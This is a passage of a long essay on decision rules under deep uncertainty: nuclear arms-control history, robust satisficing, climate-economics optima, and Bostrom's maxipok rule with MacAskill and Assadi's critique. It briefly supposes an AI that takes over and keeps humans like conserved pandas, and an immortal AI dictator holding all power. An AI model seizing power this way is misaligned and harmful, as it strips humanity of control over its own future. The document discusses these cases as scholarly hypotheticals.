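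In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, proposed a more gradual approach. Countries would first share basic science, then allow inspections and exchange more sensitive information step by step. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a modified version in December, but the American government moved on to the more ambitious plan within months. Bush's stages might have failed for the same political reasons, but they would at least have shown each side how the other behaved before either had risked much.

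### The partial measures

The UN commission dissolved in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was far weaker than the authority Baruch had wanted. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes what followed as a series of "partial measures".

Some piecemeal nuclear reforms came directly out of a near disaster. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, diplomatic messages took hours to arrive, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had one of his read out on Moscow radio to save time. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. It fixed a specific fault that the crisis had exposed, though it did not reduce the number of weapons.

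In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Radioactive fallout was a concrete evil that people in all three countries wanted to stop, whatever they thought about communism. The governments couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty didn't cover those tests, and the arms race continued with testing underground.

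The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Countries that already had nuclear weapons promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many governments also relied on an ally's weapons or decided that the drawbacks of having a bomb outweighed the benefits.

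Talks on limiting the largest arsenals produced their first agreements in 1972. The campaign group ControlAI argues in *Cold War to Code War* that these agreements did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals but helped make possible later treaties that went further. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 in the mid-2020s, still enough to destroy a great many cities.

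Signore Galilei draws the lesson that one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. That seems right about what governments were willing to sign, but it is harder to judge whether those measures made the world safe enough.

### Success or luck

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this is weaker evidence of success than it looks. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would have been 92%. At 1% a year it would have been 45%, and at 2% still 20%. Someone who at first considered 0.1% and 1% equally likely should now give the lower figure a probability of about two thirds and the higher one about one third.

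Zaidi and Dafoe raise a related problem about the early negotiations, which are a single case that one large shock could have turned out differently. They advise readers to learn from how people made decisions along the way, and not mainly from the outcome. The same advice applies to the following decades, and some of the decisions are alarming:

- On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.
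- On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into live American warning computers, which reported a massive Soviet attack.
- On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

The hotline, the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty were all in force during the incidents of 1979 and 1983, but none was designed to stop a false alarm, and the outcome in 1983 depended heavily on one man's judgement. In defence of piecemeal control, people did catch each error, and more nuclear states would have meant more warning systems that could fail. Piecemeal control probably lowered the risk of nuclear war, but avoiding one probably also required some luck.

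This doesn't show that governments should have held out for the Baruch Plan, which was not available on terms both sides would accept. It also doesn't show that partial measures are enough when a single failure could kill hundreds of millions of people. Popper's method assumes that people learn from mistakes, and with nuclear weapons they have had to learn mostly from mistakes that nearly led to catastrophe.

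### What the method needs

Piecemeal reform needs feedback, which secrecy can block. The American and Soviet governments set up the hotline within a year of the missile crisis because both knew how slowly their messages had travelled. Few people outside the Soviet Union heard about the submarine's torpedo until decades later, so nobody in Washington could draw lessons from it at the time. Zaidi and Dafoe expect secrecy to play a central role in debates over other powerful technologies too.

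Piecemeal reform also depends on being able to undo each step, because a small step that can't be undone isn't necessarily safe. Governments can dismantle warheads, repeal a bad law or withdraw from a treaty, but they can't remove the knowledge of how to build a bomb. After a large nuclear war, there might be nobody left to make the next adjustment.

Finally, reformers need time. Seventeen years passed between Baruch's speech and the hotline, and another five before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At the tenfold speed that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine, the seventeen years would shrink to about twenty months, and a legislature might need most of that time for one bill.

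In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill argues that piecemeal reform is not enough for the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field. He sees much merit in piecemeal reform and shares Popper's distrust of blueprints. But he expects many huge problems to arrive together, and the rule of solving the most urgent one first gives no way to rank them. For example, people would have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases and create abundance, or slow it down and invest in wisdom and security. MacAskill worries that piecemeal reformers would either have no answer or sacrifice the long term for short-term gains. He proposes aiming instead for viatopia, his term for a stage from which society could steer itself to an excellent future without having settled in advance what that future should be.

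Popper's defenders can reply that he did offer a way to rank problems, which is to start with the worst suffering. That rule needs to be amended for problems that become permanent. Suppose reformers can fix one problem a year. The first causes 10 units of suffering every year until they fix it. The second causes only 2 a year, but they can fix it only in the first year. If they start with the larger problem, the total suffering over fifty years is 10 + 100 = 110 units. If they start with the smaller one, it is 2 + 20 = 22. They should start with the smaller problem because it will soon become permanent, and they can work this out without describing an ideal society.

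A piecemeal reformer can also split MacAskill's question into separate choices about different uses of AI. Society could speed up AI in drug research, where trials reveal mistakes and regulators can withdraw a bad drug, while slowing down any use that would be hard to reverse. This resembles the approach of Lindblom's administrator. It works only if people can separate the uses. If a single general-purpose system both designed drugs and ran weapons, they would still face the single choice MacAskill describes.

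Someone has to weigh patients who would die waiting for a cure against people whom a hasty decision might kill later. Popper wrote that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations", which rules out sacrificing today's patients for a perfect society. But he was thinking of future happiness, and here the people affected later could die. His rule against causing misery applies to them too, so it doesn't settle who should come first.

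The reply also faces a problem with agreement, which was Popper's first reason for preferring to fight evils. In 1946 people knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that future technologies may cause no such visible harm before governments have to act, and that the accident risks of AI can seem subtle or fantastic. No victims can testify to a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, so reformers who want to prevent one have to persuade others with forecasts, and people can disagree about forecasts almost as deeply as about utopias.

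## Robust satisficing: policies that hold up across many futures

Robust satisficing means choosing a policy that works acceptably whichever forecast turns out to be right, so people who disagree about forecasts may still agree on the policy. Policy analysts recommend it for deep uncertainty, and some have built computer methods for finding such policies. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) asked whether the rule can be defended philosophically.

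Deep uncertainty differs from ordinary risk. An insurer with good records can estimate how many houses will burn down next year, but an official planning for the year 2100 may be unable to rank the plausible futures by likelihood, or even list them all. An analyst may also trust her data but have no idea which equations describe the system, or which parts of the world she can safely leave out.

### How Robust Decision Making works

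Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed Robust Decision Making at RAND, an American research organisation, around the turn of the millennium. (Steven Popper is not the philosopher of the previous section.) Planners had long used scenarios, but usually only two or three, written out as stories. Robust Decision Making uses a computer to produce hundreds or thousands. The analysts:

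1. build a model of the system they want to influence;
2. list the policies they might adopt;
3. generate many futures by varying the uncertain parts of the model within plausible limits;
4. score each policy in each future;
5. look for the conditions under which each policy fails;
6. revise the policies, or add new ones, and run the analysis again.

A conventional analysis would give each future a probability and pick the policy with the highest expected value. In Robust Decision Making, analysts put off that judgement and first ask what would have to be true for a policy to turn out badly, which gives people something more definite to argue about. In the last step, they try to invent options that depend less on what is uncertain, much as Simon's students did.

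The scores often measure regret, which is the gap between a policy's result in a given future and the result of the best available policy in that future. Lempert, Popper and Bankes defined a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad found no account of how small the regret must be, and presume that the people making the decision have to set the threshold.

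### Taxes, subsidies or both

In an early application of these steps, *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should cut carbon dioxide emissions by taxing carbon, subsidising cleaner technology, or both. In textbook economics, the tax alone is the most efficient policy if markets work well. But early buyers of a new technology may help others, because production gets cheaper as manufacturers gain experience and later buyers learn whether the technology works. Nobody knew how large those benefits were.

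The model was a simulated economy of many producers, each choosing among energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The producers differed in what they wanted from a technology and in how much risk they would accept. They learned about new technologies from others who had tried them. About fifteen inputs were uncertain, and Robalino and Lempert kept only combinations of values that fitted current emissions, the current mix of technologies and how fast technologies had spread in the past. They found 1,611 such combinations, across which annual emissions over the next century ranged from about 1 billion tonnes to more than 30 billion.

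The policies changed in response to events. The tax started at $100 a tonne and rose by 5% a year, but fell back to $100 if the world economy began to shrink. The subsidy started at 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended permanently once that technology had half the market, or after fifteen years if the technology had not reached a fifth. The measure of success was the present value of total world output from 1995 to 2045. Each policy's regret was how far it fell short of the best policy under the same conditions.

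Comparing policies across all the uncertain inputs was impractical, so the analysis focused on the five that mattered most. The subsidy alone was never a viable response. The tax alone did best when producers were similar and early buyers did little to help others. Combining the tax with a subsidy did best when producers' preferences differed and either costs fell substantially with experience or producers could learn a lot from one another. In those conditions, some producers were already close to switching, so the subsidy persuaded them to switch and everyone else gained from their experience.

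Robalino and Lempert then searched roughly 5,000 points across the full range of inputs for counterexamples. In the new cases where the tax alone performed best, producers learned little or nothing from each other, or energy costs had no effect on economic growth. Robalino and Lempert acknowledged that a search like this can miss exceptions. They also could not relate their model of learning to any real data.

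In this study, policymakers need only think that the probability of large benefits from early adoption is above roughly a third to prefer the combined policy. They don't have to agree on a figure as long as all their figures are higher than that. But the comparison sets no threshold for a good enough outcome, so it hardly counts as a study of satisficing, even though it is one of robustness.

The method also had two advantages here that fast technological change would weaken. Analysts used history to rule out many combinations of inputs, but they would have much less to check a model against for a technology without a history. The subsidy could also run for fifteen years before anyone had to judge it.

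There may also be futures nobody has listed. Mogensen and Thorstad mention the argument that a policy that does acceptably in every listed future is more likely to avoid catastrophe in the unlisted ones, but they are not sure they would endorse it. I expect this argument to fail when the listed futures all come from one model, because any possibility the model misses will be missing from all of them.

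### How much the threshold decides

In a small example with four possible futures, policy A does very well in three and badly in the fourth, while policy B gives the same middling result in all four.

| | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 77.5 | 50 |
| **Policy B** | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

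Someone who considers the four futures equally likely and maximises expected value picks A. Someone who minimises the largest regret picks B, because A can fall 50 short of the best available result and B at most 40. A robust satisficer counts the futures in which each policy is good enough, so their choice depends on the threshold for "good enough".

| Threshold | A is good enough in | B is good enough in | More robust |
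|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or below | 4 futures | 4 futures | Neither |
| Above 10, up to 60 | 3 futures | 4 futures | B |
| Above 60, up to 100 | 3 futures | None | A |

At a threshold of 50 the robust choice is B, and at 70 it is A. B passes in every future at a threshold of 60 but fails in all of them at 61, although the policies have not changed. People who could not agree on probabilities may argue about the threshold instead, and anyone who already favours A has a reason to ask for a high one.

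Sometimes what the scores represent suggests a threshold. If a score of 10 means famine and 60 means a modest living for everyone, most people would set the threshold somewhere between the two, and B wins at any point in that range. If 10 means a modest living and 60 means comfort, the choice is much more open.

A high threshold can also make the rule favor reckless policies. With a threshold of 70, policy A passes in three futures and B in none. That would still be true if A led to human extinction in the fourth, because the count doesn't reflect how badly a policy fails. Bostrom's maxipok, a rule of similar form, avoids this problem by setting the threshold at existential catastrophe.

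### Whether probabilities come back in

The philosopher John Broome advised climate policymakers to estimate the probabilities as well as they can and then maximise expected value. The case for robustness starts with the objection that a policy that is best on that estimate may be poor, or even catastrophic, on other estimates that the evidence doesn't rule out.

Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the complaint also applies to several rules designed for people without precise probabilities. One such rule permits any policy that comes out best on at least one admissible estimate, so in the climate study it would probably permit the tax, the subsidy or both. Another judges each policy by its lowest expected value across the admissible estimates and ignores how it does on the rest. Advocates of robustness care about how a policy does on most of the estimates.

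But "most" requires some way of counting futures, which looks very much like assigning them probabilities. In the example above, saying that A passes in three futures out of four gives each future the same weight. A 1972 paper on robustness in operations research acknowledged that its measure gave the same answers as treating all outcomes as equally likely, with a value of 1 for each acceptable outcome and 0 for the rest.

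The weights can decide the result. Suppose policy C passes a threshold of 50 only in futures 3 and 4, so A beats it three to two. If the analysts then split future 4 into three versions with different causes, C passes in four of the six futures and A still passes in three. To decide which count is right, they would have to estimate how likely future 4 is.

Counting probability estimates instead of futures seems vulnerable to an older argument by the statistician Leonard Savage. Suppose someone is 50% confident that the chance of severe damage is 10% and 50% confident that it is 30%. Her overall probability of severe damage is then 20%. Because this is a precise probability, she can go back to maximising expected value.

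Mogensen and Thorstad offer a way to avoid Savage's conclusion. His argument works if exactly one of the estimates is correct and the decision-maker is unsure which. But some philosophers hold that when the evidence is incomplete, the right opinion is equally incomplete, and only the whole range of estimates represents it. On this view, no single estimate is the true one, and the weights on the estimates are not probabilities but measures of how much of the range supports a policy.

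Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that everyone will accept this. Users of these methods often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails for the usual form of Robust Decision Making, which counts futures, because exactly one future will come true. They find it harder to deny that this form implicitly relies on probabilities.

The objection does less damage in some cases than in others. At a threshold of 50, policy B passes wherever A does and in future 4 as well, so no weighting of the futures could make A more robust. Where each policy passes in futures where the other fails, analysts can do what Robalino and Lempert did and work out the probability at which the choice changes. If future 4 has probability *p*, the expected value of policy A is

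100(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 100 − 90*p*,

which exceeds B's 60 as long as *p* is below about 44%. A committee of expected-value maximisers whose estimates run from 5% to 30% can choose A without settling on a figure. They are using probabilities, but they need to know far less about them.

### Why settle for good enough?

Robustness doesn't require a threshold. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed considering every assignment of probabilities to the futures and choosing the policy that is best under the largest share of those assignments. Lempert has named this rule as an inspiration, but it is a way of optimising, so Mogensen and Thorstad ask what satisficing adds to robustness.

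Simon's reason for satisficing was that searching for options takes time and effort, which doesn't apply here because the policies have already been listed and scored. Slote's version would have a different problem, since it lets people choose a worse option when a better one is just as easy to get. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest requiring policies to be robustly satisfactory, then using other criteria to choose among those that are. This lets people reject a policy that another policy beats in every future.

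The positive argument for robust satisficing comes from voting theory. It compares each admissible assignment of probabilities to a member of a committee. Under Starr's rule, each member votes for the policy with the highest expected value by her probabilities, and the policy with the most votes wins. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, in which each member votes for every policy she finds good enough.

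Suppose 60% of the committee favours a combined tax and subsidy and 40% favours the tax alone, so the combined policy wins. Then someone proposes a second combined policy with a more generous subsidy, and the 60% splits evenly between the two. Under Starr's rule the tax now wins with 40%, although most of the committee still prefers a combined policy. Under approval voting, members who accept one combined policy will presumably accept the other, so the tax doesn't benefit from the split. Analysts can divide any policy into as many variants as they like, so a rule sensitive to such divisions will give arbitrary results.

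This defence works only if the standard for approval stays the same when the list of policies changes, and a standard based on regret can change. In the earlier example, if a policy is good enough in any future where its regret is at most 45, policy B is good enough in all four futures and policy A in three. We can then add a policy D that scores 130 in futures 1 and 2 and 0 in the other two.

| | Regret in futures 1 and 2 | Regret in future 3 | Regret in future 4 | Passes (regret at most 45) | Passes (score at least 50) |
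|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 30 | 0 | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| **Policy B** | 70 | 40 | 0 | 2 | **4** |
| **Policy D** | 0 | 100 | 60 | 2 | 2 |

Adding D changes the top-ranked option from B to A if the standard is regret, even though D doesn't rank first by either standard. With a fixed threshold of 50, B ranks first with or without D. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the usual RAND definition of robustness and recommend a fixed threshold.

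Lempert, Popper and Bankes defended regret because decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish later compared with the alternatives. That matters to anyone who has to answer to voters, but using regret has an odd consequence for disasters. If a runaway greenhouse effect made the planet uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret. Mogensen and Thorstad would still call that outcome a catastrophe, and it would also count as one under a fixed threshold.

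Regret keeps some information that a fixed threshold discards. If one policy scores 40 in some future and another scores 5, both fail a threshold of 50, but the difference between them may be millions of lives. Analysts could apply the threshold first and then compare how badly the policies do in the futures where they fail.

Mogensen and Thorstad don't claim to have settled the matter. They think the greatest obstacle is that approval voting may be better than voting for a single favourite but still worse than some other method that needs no threshold. There is also no track record, since the policies will play out over many decades. Existing studies of these tools look at how people use them today.

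### The shifting optimum in climate economics

Climate economics is a good test of whether optimising under deep uncertainty gives reliable advice, because economists have calculated the best amount of global warming several times. The best-known calculations use DICE, a model created by the economist William Nordhaus. It balances the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming and finds the emissions path with the greatest total welfare, giving less weight to later welfare.

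Nordhaus used the 2016 version of DICE to calculate an optimal warming of 3.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments had committed to keeping warming well below 2 °C and trying for 1.5 °C. In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, Hänsel, Drupp and Johansson (2020) kept the basic structure of DICE but replaced its inputs one by one with newer ones, and the optimum fell.

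| Assumptions, each row adding to the one above | Optimal warming in 2100 |
|---|---|
| DICE-2016 with Nordhaus's inputs | 3.5 °C |
| Newer carbon cycle and temperature response | Just under 3 °C |
| Higher estimates of damage | 2.2 °C |
| Lower emissions of other greenhouse gases | 2.0 °C |
| Earlier carbon removal, and limits on how fast emissions can fall | 2.0 °C |

All these figures use Nordhaus's way of weighing the future against the present. Replacing the damage estimate made the largest difference, raising the projected loss at 3 °C of warming from 2.1% of world output to 6.7%.

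The remaining input is partly ethical. Economists commonly set the yearly discount rate on future consumption at

*r* = δ + η*g*,

where *g* is economic growth, δ is the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later, and η says how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people. Nordhaus used 1.5% for δ and 1.45 for η. In a survey of 173 experts, the median answers were 0.5% and 1. With growth at 2% a year, Nordhaus's rate is 4.4% and the experts' is 2.5%. Damage of $1 million a century from now then counts as about $13,500 today at Nordhaus's rate, and about $85,000 at the experts'.

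With those median answers, the optimum in the fully updated model is 1.4 °C. Hänsel and colleagues also ran the model separately with each expert's answers. The median optimum was then 1.8 °C, and the middle two thirds ranged from 1.2 °C to 2.2 °C. That spread comes from disagreement about what people owe to later generations, so more climate measurements would not remove it.

Nordhaus has revised the model too. In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) gave it a new carbon cycle, let policy act on nearly all greenhouse gases and lowered the average discount rate for this century from 4.2% to 3.9%. They estimated that 3 °C of warming would cause a loss of 3.1% of output, including one percentage point for tipping points and half a point, set by judgement, for effects that nobody has reliably measured. The version published the following year (Barrage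 and Nordhaus, 2024) reported an optimum of 2.6 °C. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature*, by Wijst, Bosello and Dasgupta, compares several models and puts the optimum below 2 °C with central estimates of damage and discounting.

A government that had taken the 2016 optimum as its target would have aimed for almost a degree more warming than the same model's current optimum, a difference nearly twice the gap between the two Paris targets. This supports the complaint about best guesses, especially since the 2016 figure came with no indication of how much it might change.

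An optimiser can fairly answer that the figure changed because people learned more, and that even the old one would have required more action than governments were taking. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate the average price on carbon dioxide emissions under existing policies at about $6 a tonne. The optimal price for 2020 was $37 in the original DICE. In the updated model of Hänsel and colleagues, the middle 95% of expert views gave prices from $21 to $528. This range is very wide, but all of it is above $6, so a government could have raised its carbon price with some confidence while economists still disagreed about the best one. It would have learned this by running an optimising model many times and looking for advice that held despite the disagreements.

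### A fixed limit on warming

The Paris limits work like thresholds. According to *Optimal climate policy with negative emissions* (2023), they did not come from a cost-benefit analysis. Economists usually take the limit as given and look for the cheapest way to stay within it, so they use a threshold for the outcome and optimise how to meet it.

With a warming limit, governments don't have to agree on a discount rate, but whoever picks the number still has to judge how much people should pay now to protect people later. In DICE-2023, the loss from warming is about 0.35% of output multiplied by the square of the warming in °C, which is 0.8% at 1.5 °C, 1.4% at 2 °C and 3.1% at 3 °C. The curve has no jump at 2 °C, so it gives no reason to prefer that limit to 1.9 °C or 2.1 °C. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that the curve may leave out damage that sets in abruptly at 1.5 °C or 2 °C. If such damage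 exists, the case for the limit would be much stronger.

A government must also decide how sure it wants to be of staying within the limit. Hänsel and colleagues leave uncertainty out of their calculations, but they note that keeping warming below 2 °C in 95% of cases, for instance, would take stricter policies than their central results suggest. The limit itself can be out of reach. Barrage and Nordhaus find that 1.5 °C is not feasible in their model without unrealistically fast emissions cuts or a catastrophic fall in output. Governments then have to accept a higher limit or find new options, such as better ways of removing carbon from the air.

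Unlike a single optimum, the 2 °C limit could be acceptable to people with quite different views about later generations. In the updated model, 76% of the experts' views on discounting lead to an optimum below 2 °C, so the experts who hold them could accept that limit without giving up anything they wanted. Only 32% lead to an optimum below 1.5 °C, so a 1.5 °C limit would require about two thirds of the experts to go further than their own views on discounting justify.

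## Bostrom's rule: maximise the chance of an OK outcome

Under Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule, people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning a future in which humanity avoids existential catastrophe. Like the 2 °C limit, the rule sets a threshold, but for humanity's entire future rather than for one quantity over a century or so. Bostrom reached the rule from utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much welfare as possible, although the term "OK outcome" suggests a more modest aim.

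### From astronomical waste to maxipok

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered how much humanity loses by waiting to settle space. In the meantime, stars burn through energy that could support enormous numbers of people. Bostrom argued that this loss does not mean utilitarians should want humanity to develop technology as fast as it can, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades.

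Suppose a settled future would last a billion years and produce the same value every year. A ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million of the total value. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would gain 1% of it, as much as a ten-million-year delay would lose. Bostrom gave a similar figure and concluded that utilitarians could simplify "maximise expected welfare" to "minimise existential risk".

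He repeated the argument without assuming space settlement in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, 10¹⁶ people could live. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. Someone who gives less weight to people who may never exist, or who distrusts calculations with such tiny probabilities, can reject that figure and still think extinction extremely bad.

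Bostrom distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. No option removes every risk of extinction, so the worst case is always that humanity is about to end. Under maximin, people should therefore do whatever would be best if extinction were imminent, which might mean throwing a party.

Maxipok sets a threshold for what counts as an OK outcome but not for how probable that outcome must be, so a society with a 95% chance of an OK outcome should still try for 96%. Like Simon's, the threshold is a method for making decisions, and Bostrom never claimed that an OK future would leave nothing to improve. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the futures without one. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the expected value of the future is *P* × *K*. An optimiser who can change *P* but not *K* should maximise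 *P*. Most of the dispute over maxipok is about whether people can change *K* as well.

### How good is OK?

The threshold depends on what counts as a drastic loss of potential. In 2013 Bostrom listed four ways this could happen: humanity could die out, stagnate permanently, reach its full technological powers in a dismally flawed form, or reach them in good shape and then ruin its prospects. An OK outcome therefore requires more than survival. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine an AI that takes over and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas.

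The list doesn't say how much humanity has to lose. The table tries out three answers on some imaginary futures, whose values are invented.

| Future | Share of the best feasible value | OK if "drastic" means losing over 90% | OK if it means losing over 50% | OK if it means losing over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0% | No | No | No |
| Permanent, brutal dictatorship | 5% | No | No | No |
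| Comfortable society that stops learning | 30% | Yes | No | No |
| Free society with some lasting injustice | 70% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Near-best future | 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

By the verdicts in the middle column, turning the comfortable society into the free one counts for as much as preventing extinction, but by those in the column to its left, it counts for nothing. In the last column, only a near-best future is OK, so maxipok would require aiming for one and would no longer be a modest alternative to seeking the best.

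The philosopher Hilary Greaves surveyed possible definitions in *Concepts of Existential Catastrophe* (2024) and asked, among other things, whether an existential catastrophe is a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. Suppose a dictatorship controls the world, with a one-in-a-million chance of a return to freedom. Humanity has kept its potential in one sense, because an excellent future is still possible, but it has lost nearly all the expected value. Expected value seems the better measure here. But to use it, people have to estimate how good the future will be on average, which is much of the work maxipok was meant to avoid.

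### The world government case

MacAskill and Assadi are mainly interested in losses too small to count as drastic. In their example, advanced bioweapons have made it possible for small terrorist groups to kill everyone on Earth. Governments can form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. The result would still be OK, so maxipok implies that governments should form the world government.

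To compare the gain with the loss, MacAskill and Assadi measure each action *x* against a baseline *b*, in which people waste the time or money they could have used. They define:

- *Px* and *Pb* as the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe with the action and with the baseline;
- *Kx* and *Kb* as the expected value of the future with each, given that no catastrophe happens.

If a catastrophe is worth zero, the action has an expected value of *PxKx* and the baseline *PbKb*. Adding and subtracting *PxKb* splits the difference into two parts:

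impact = (*Px* − *Pb*)*Kb* + *Px*(*Kx* − *Kb*).

The first part, the existential impact, comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second, the trajectory impact, comes from changing how good the future is without one. (If some catastrophes are worse than nothing, such as a future of lasting misery, the formula needs another term.)

In the example, if the future without a world government has a value of 1, then *Pb* = 0.99, *Px* = 1, *Kb* = 1 and *Kx* = 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. The net effect is −0.04, so governments would make the future worse on average by following maxipok.

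A government that removes an extinction risk of *q* but reduces all later value by a share *L* does more good than harm only if *L* is smaller than *q*. A 5% loss would be well worth accepting to remove a 20% risk of extinction. The case therefore shows only that the loss can outweigh a small reduction in risk, not that governments should care less about survival.

### Dichotomy

Maxipok would still be a good guide if such trade-offs never arose. Bostrom acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call a strict version of this idea Dichotomy. It holds that the values of possible futures cluster either near zero or near some very high value, and that no action can move a future outside those clusters.

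This defends maxipok only if the upper cluster is very narrow. If every surviving civilisation achieved between 99.9% and 100% of the best possible value, a world government could reduce value by at most 0.1%, and removing a 1% risk of extinction would outweigh that loss. If the range were 90% to 100%, the 5% loss could fall entirely within the cluster and still outweigh the gain. The less people can change the probability of catastrophe, the narrower the cluster must be.

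A defender of Dichotomy could argue that value has a fairly low upper limit, or that the best uses of resources are vastly better than nearly all others. Bostrom's defence relied more on what civilisations would do with their time.

### Would surviving societies converge on the good?

Bostrom suggested that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi compare this with gravity. An object that comes close enough to a planet falls into orbit or hits it, and one that stays farther away escapes. Similarly, any society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on to achieve 90%, because its members would keep learning what is good and acting on it.

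Their counterexample is an immortal dictator, perhaps an AI or a human mind running on a computer, who holds all the power in the world. There would be no rivals, so competition would not push society in any particular direction. The dictator might discover what is morally good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. The future could be anything from terrible to excellent, depending on what the dictator wanted.

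Convergence seems more likely if power stays with many people who all grow very rich. MacAskill and Assadi consider an argument based on the utility function

*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*),

where *x* is spending on oneself and *y* is spending on moral aims. Each extra unit of *x* adds less than the one before, while each unit of *y* adds about the same amount. For example, let *U* = ln(*x*) + *y*/1,000,000, with both amounts in dollars. Another dollar spent on oneself adds 1/*x*, which is more than a moral dollar adds until *x* reaches $1 million. Someone with less than that spends nothing on moral aims. Someone with $2 million spends half, and someone with $1 billion spends 99.9%. A person needs only a weak moral preference to end up spending almost everything on it, provided they become rich enough.

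But not all selfish desires fade this way. Someone who wants to live as long as possible, or to own as many galaxies as possible, could spend any amount on it. Competition for status can also use up unlimited resources. A person who wants to be the richest in the world stops wanting more once nobody else comes close, but if many people want this, each keeps needing more than the others. Even people who spend their fortunes on moral aims may choose the wrong ones, such as building endless temples to a favourite god.

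A commenter on *Against Maxipok* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi's Effective Altruism Forum summary of their argument, wrote that some moral preferences would tend to converge. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, they can share everything they know and still disagree. If both want to do whatever is right, and are unsure what that is, sharing evidence should bring their views closer together. The commenter added that this would make outcomes similar whatever is actually good. That similarity might be enough to support maxipok, even if the outcomes were mediocre. If nearly all surviving societies reached the same mediocre state regardless of what anyone did today, *K* would be low but people could do little to change it, so reducing the risk of catastrophe would still be the best way to help.

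Societies might also reach a very good future without agreeing on values. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will come to hold the right moral view and act on it, but they are more hopeful about trade between people with different values. Suppose two groups each control half of the nearby stars and half of the distant ones. The first group gives 90% weight to what happens nearby and 10% to what happens far away, and the second has the opposite priorities. Without trade, each group achieves 50% of what it wants. If the first group trades its distant stars for the second group's nearby ones, each achieves 90%.

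Such a deal depends on the groups wanting different things, and it is much harder to reach when one group's ideal horrifies another. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that someone could extract concessions by threatening to create what others most want to avoid. If one person or faction holds all the power, nobody else has anything to trade. Whether trade can make the future go well may therefore depend on how widely people share power and whether they can enforce agreements. People can influence both in ways that don't prevent an existential catastrophe, so if a good future depends on trade, they have more to work on than maxipok suggests.

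### Divided resources and uncertain values

Civilisation may never settle on one set of values. If different groups control different star systems, some may use their resources extremely well and others may waste them. MacAskill and Assadi point out that the future's value could then be anywhere from near zero to near the maximum, depending on how much each group controls. Individuals might also split their own resources between good, selfish and mistaken uses.

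Suppose that civilisation has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, that groups with good values would control 30% of its resources, and that the other groups would produce nothing of value. One project could raise that chance by one percentage point, and another could raise the good groups' share by one point.

| | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Share used well | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
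| Baseline | 90% | 30% | 0.270 | – |
| Reduce the risk | 91% | 30% | 0.273 | 0.003 |
| Improve the share | 90% | 31% | 0.279 | 0.009 |

Improving the share does three times as much good, because survival is worth less when civilisation wastes most of what it has. The table doesn't account for difficulty, and removing a point of risk may be far easier than gaining a point of share.

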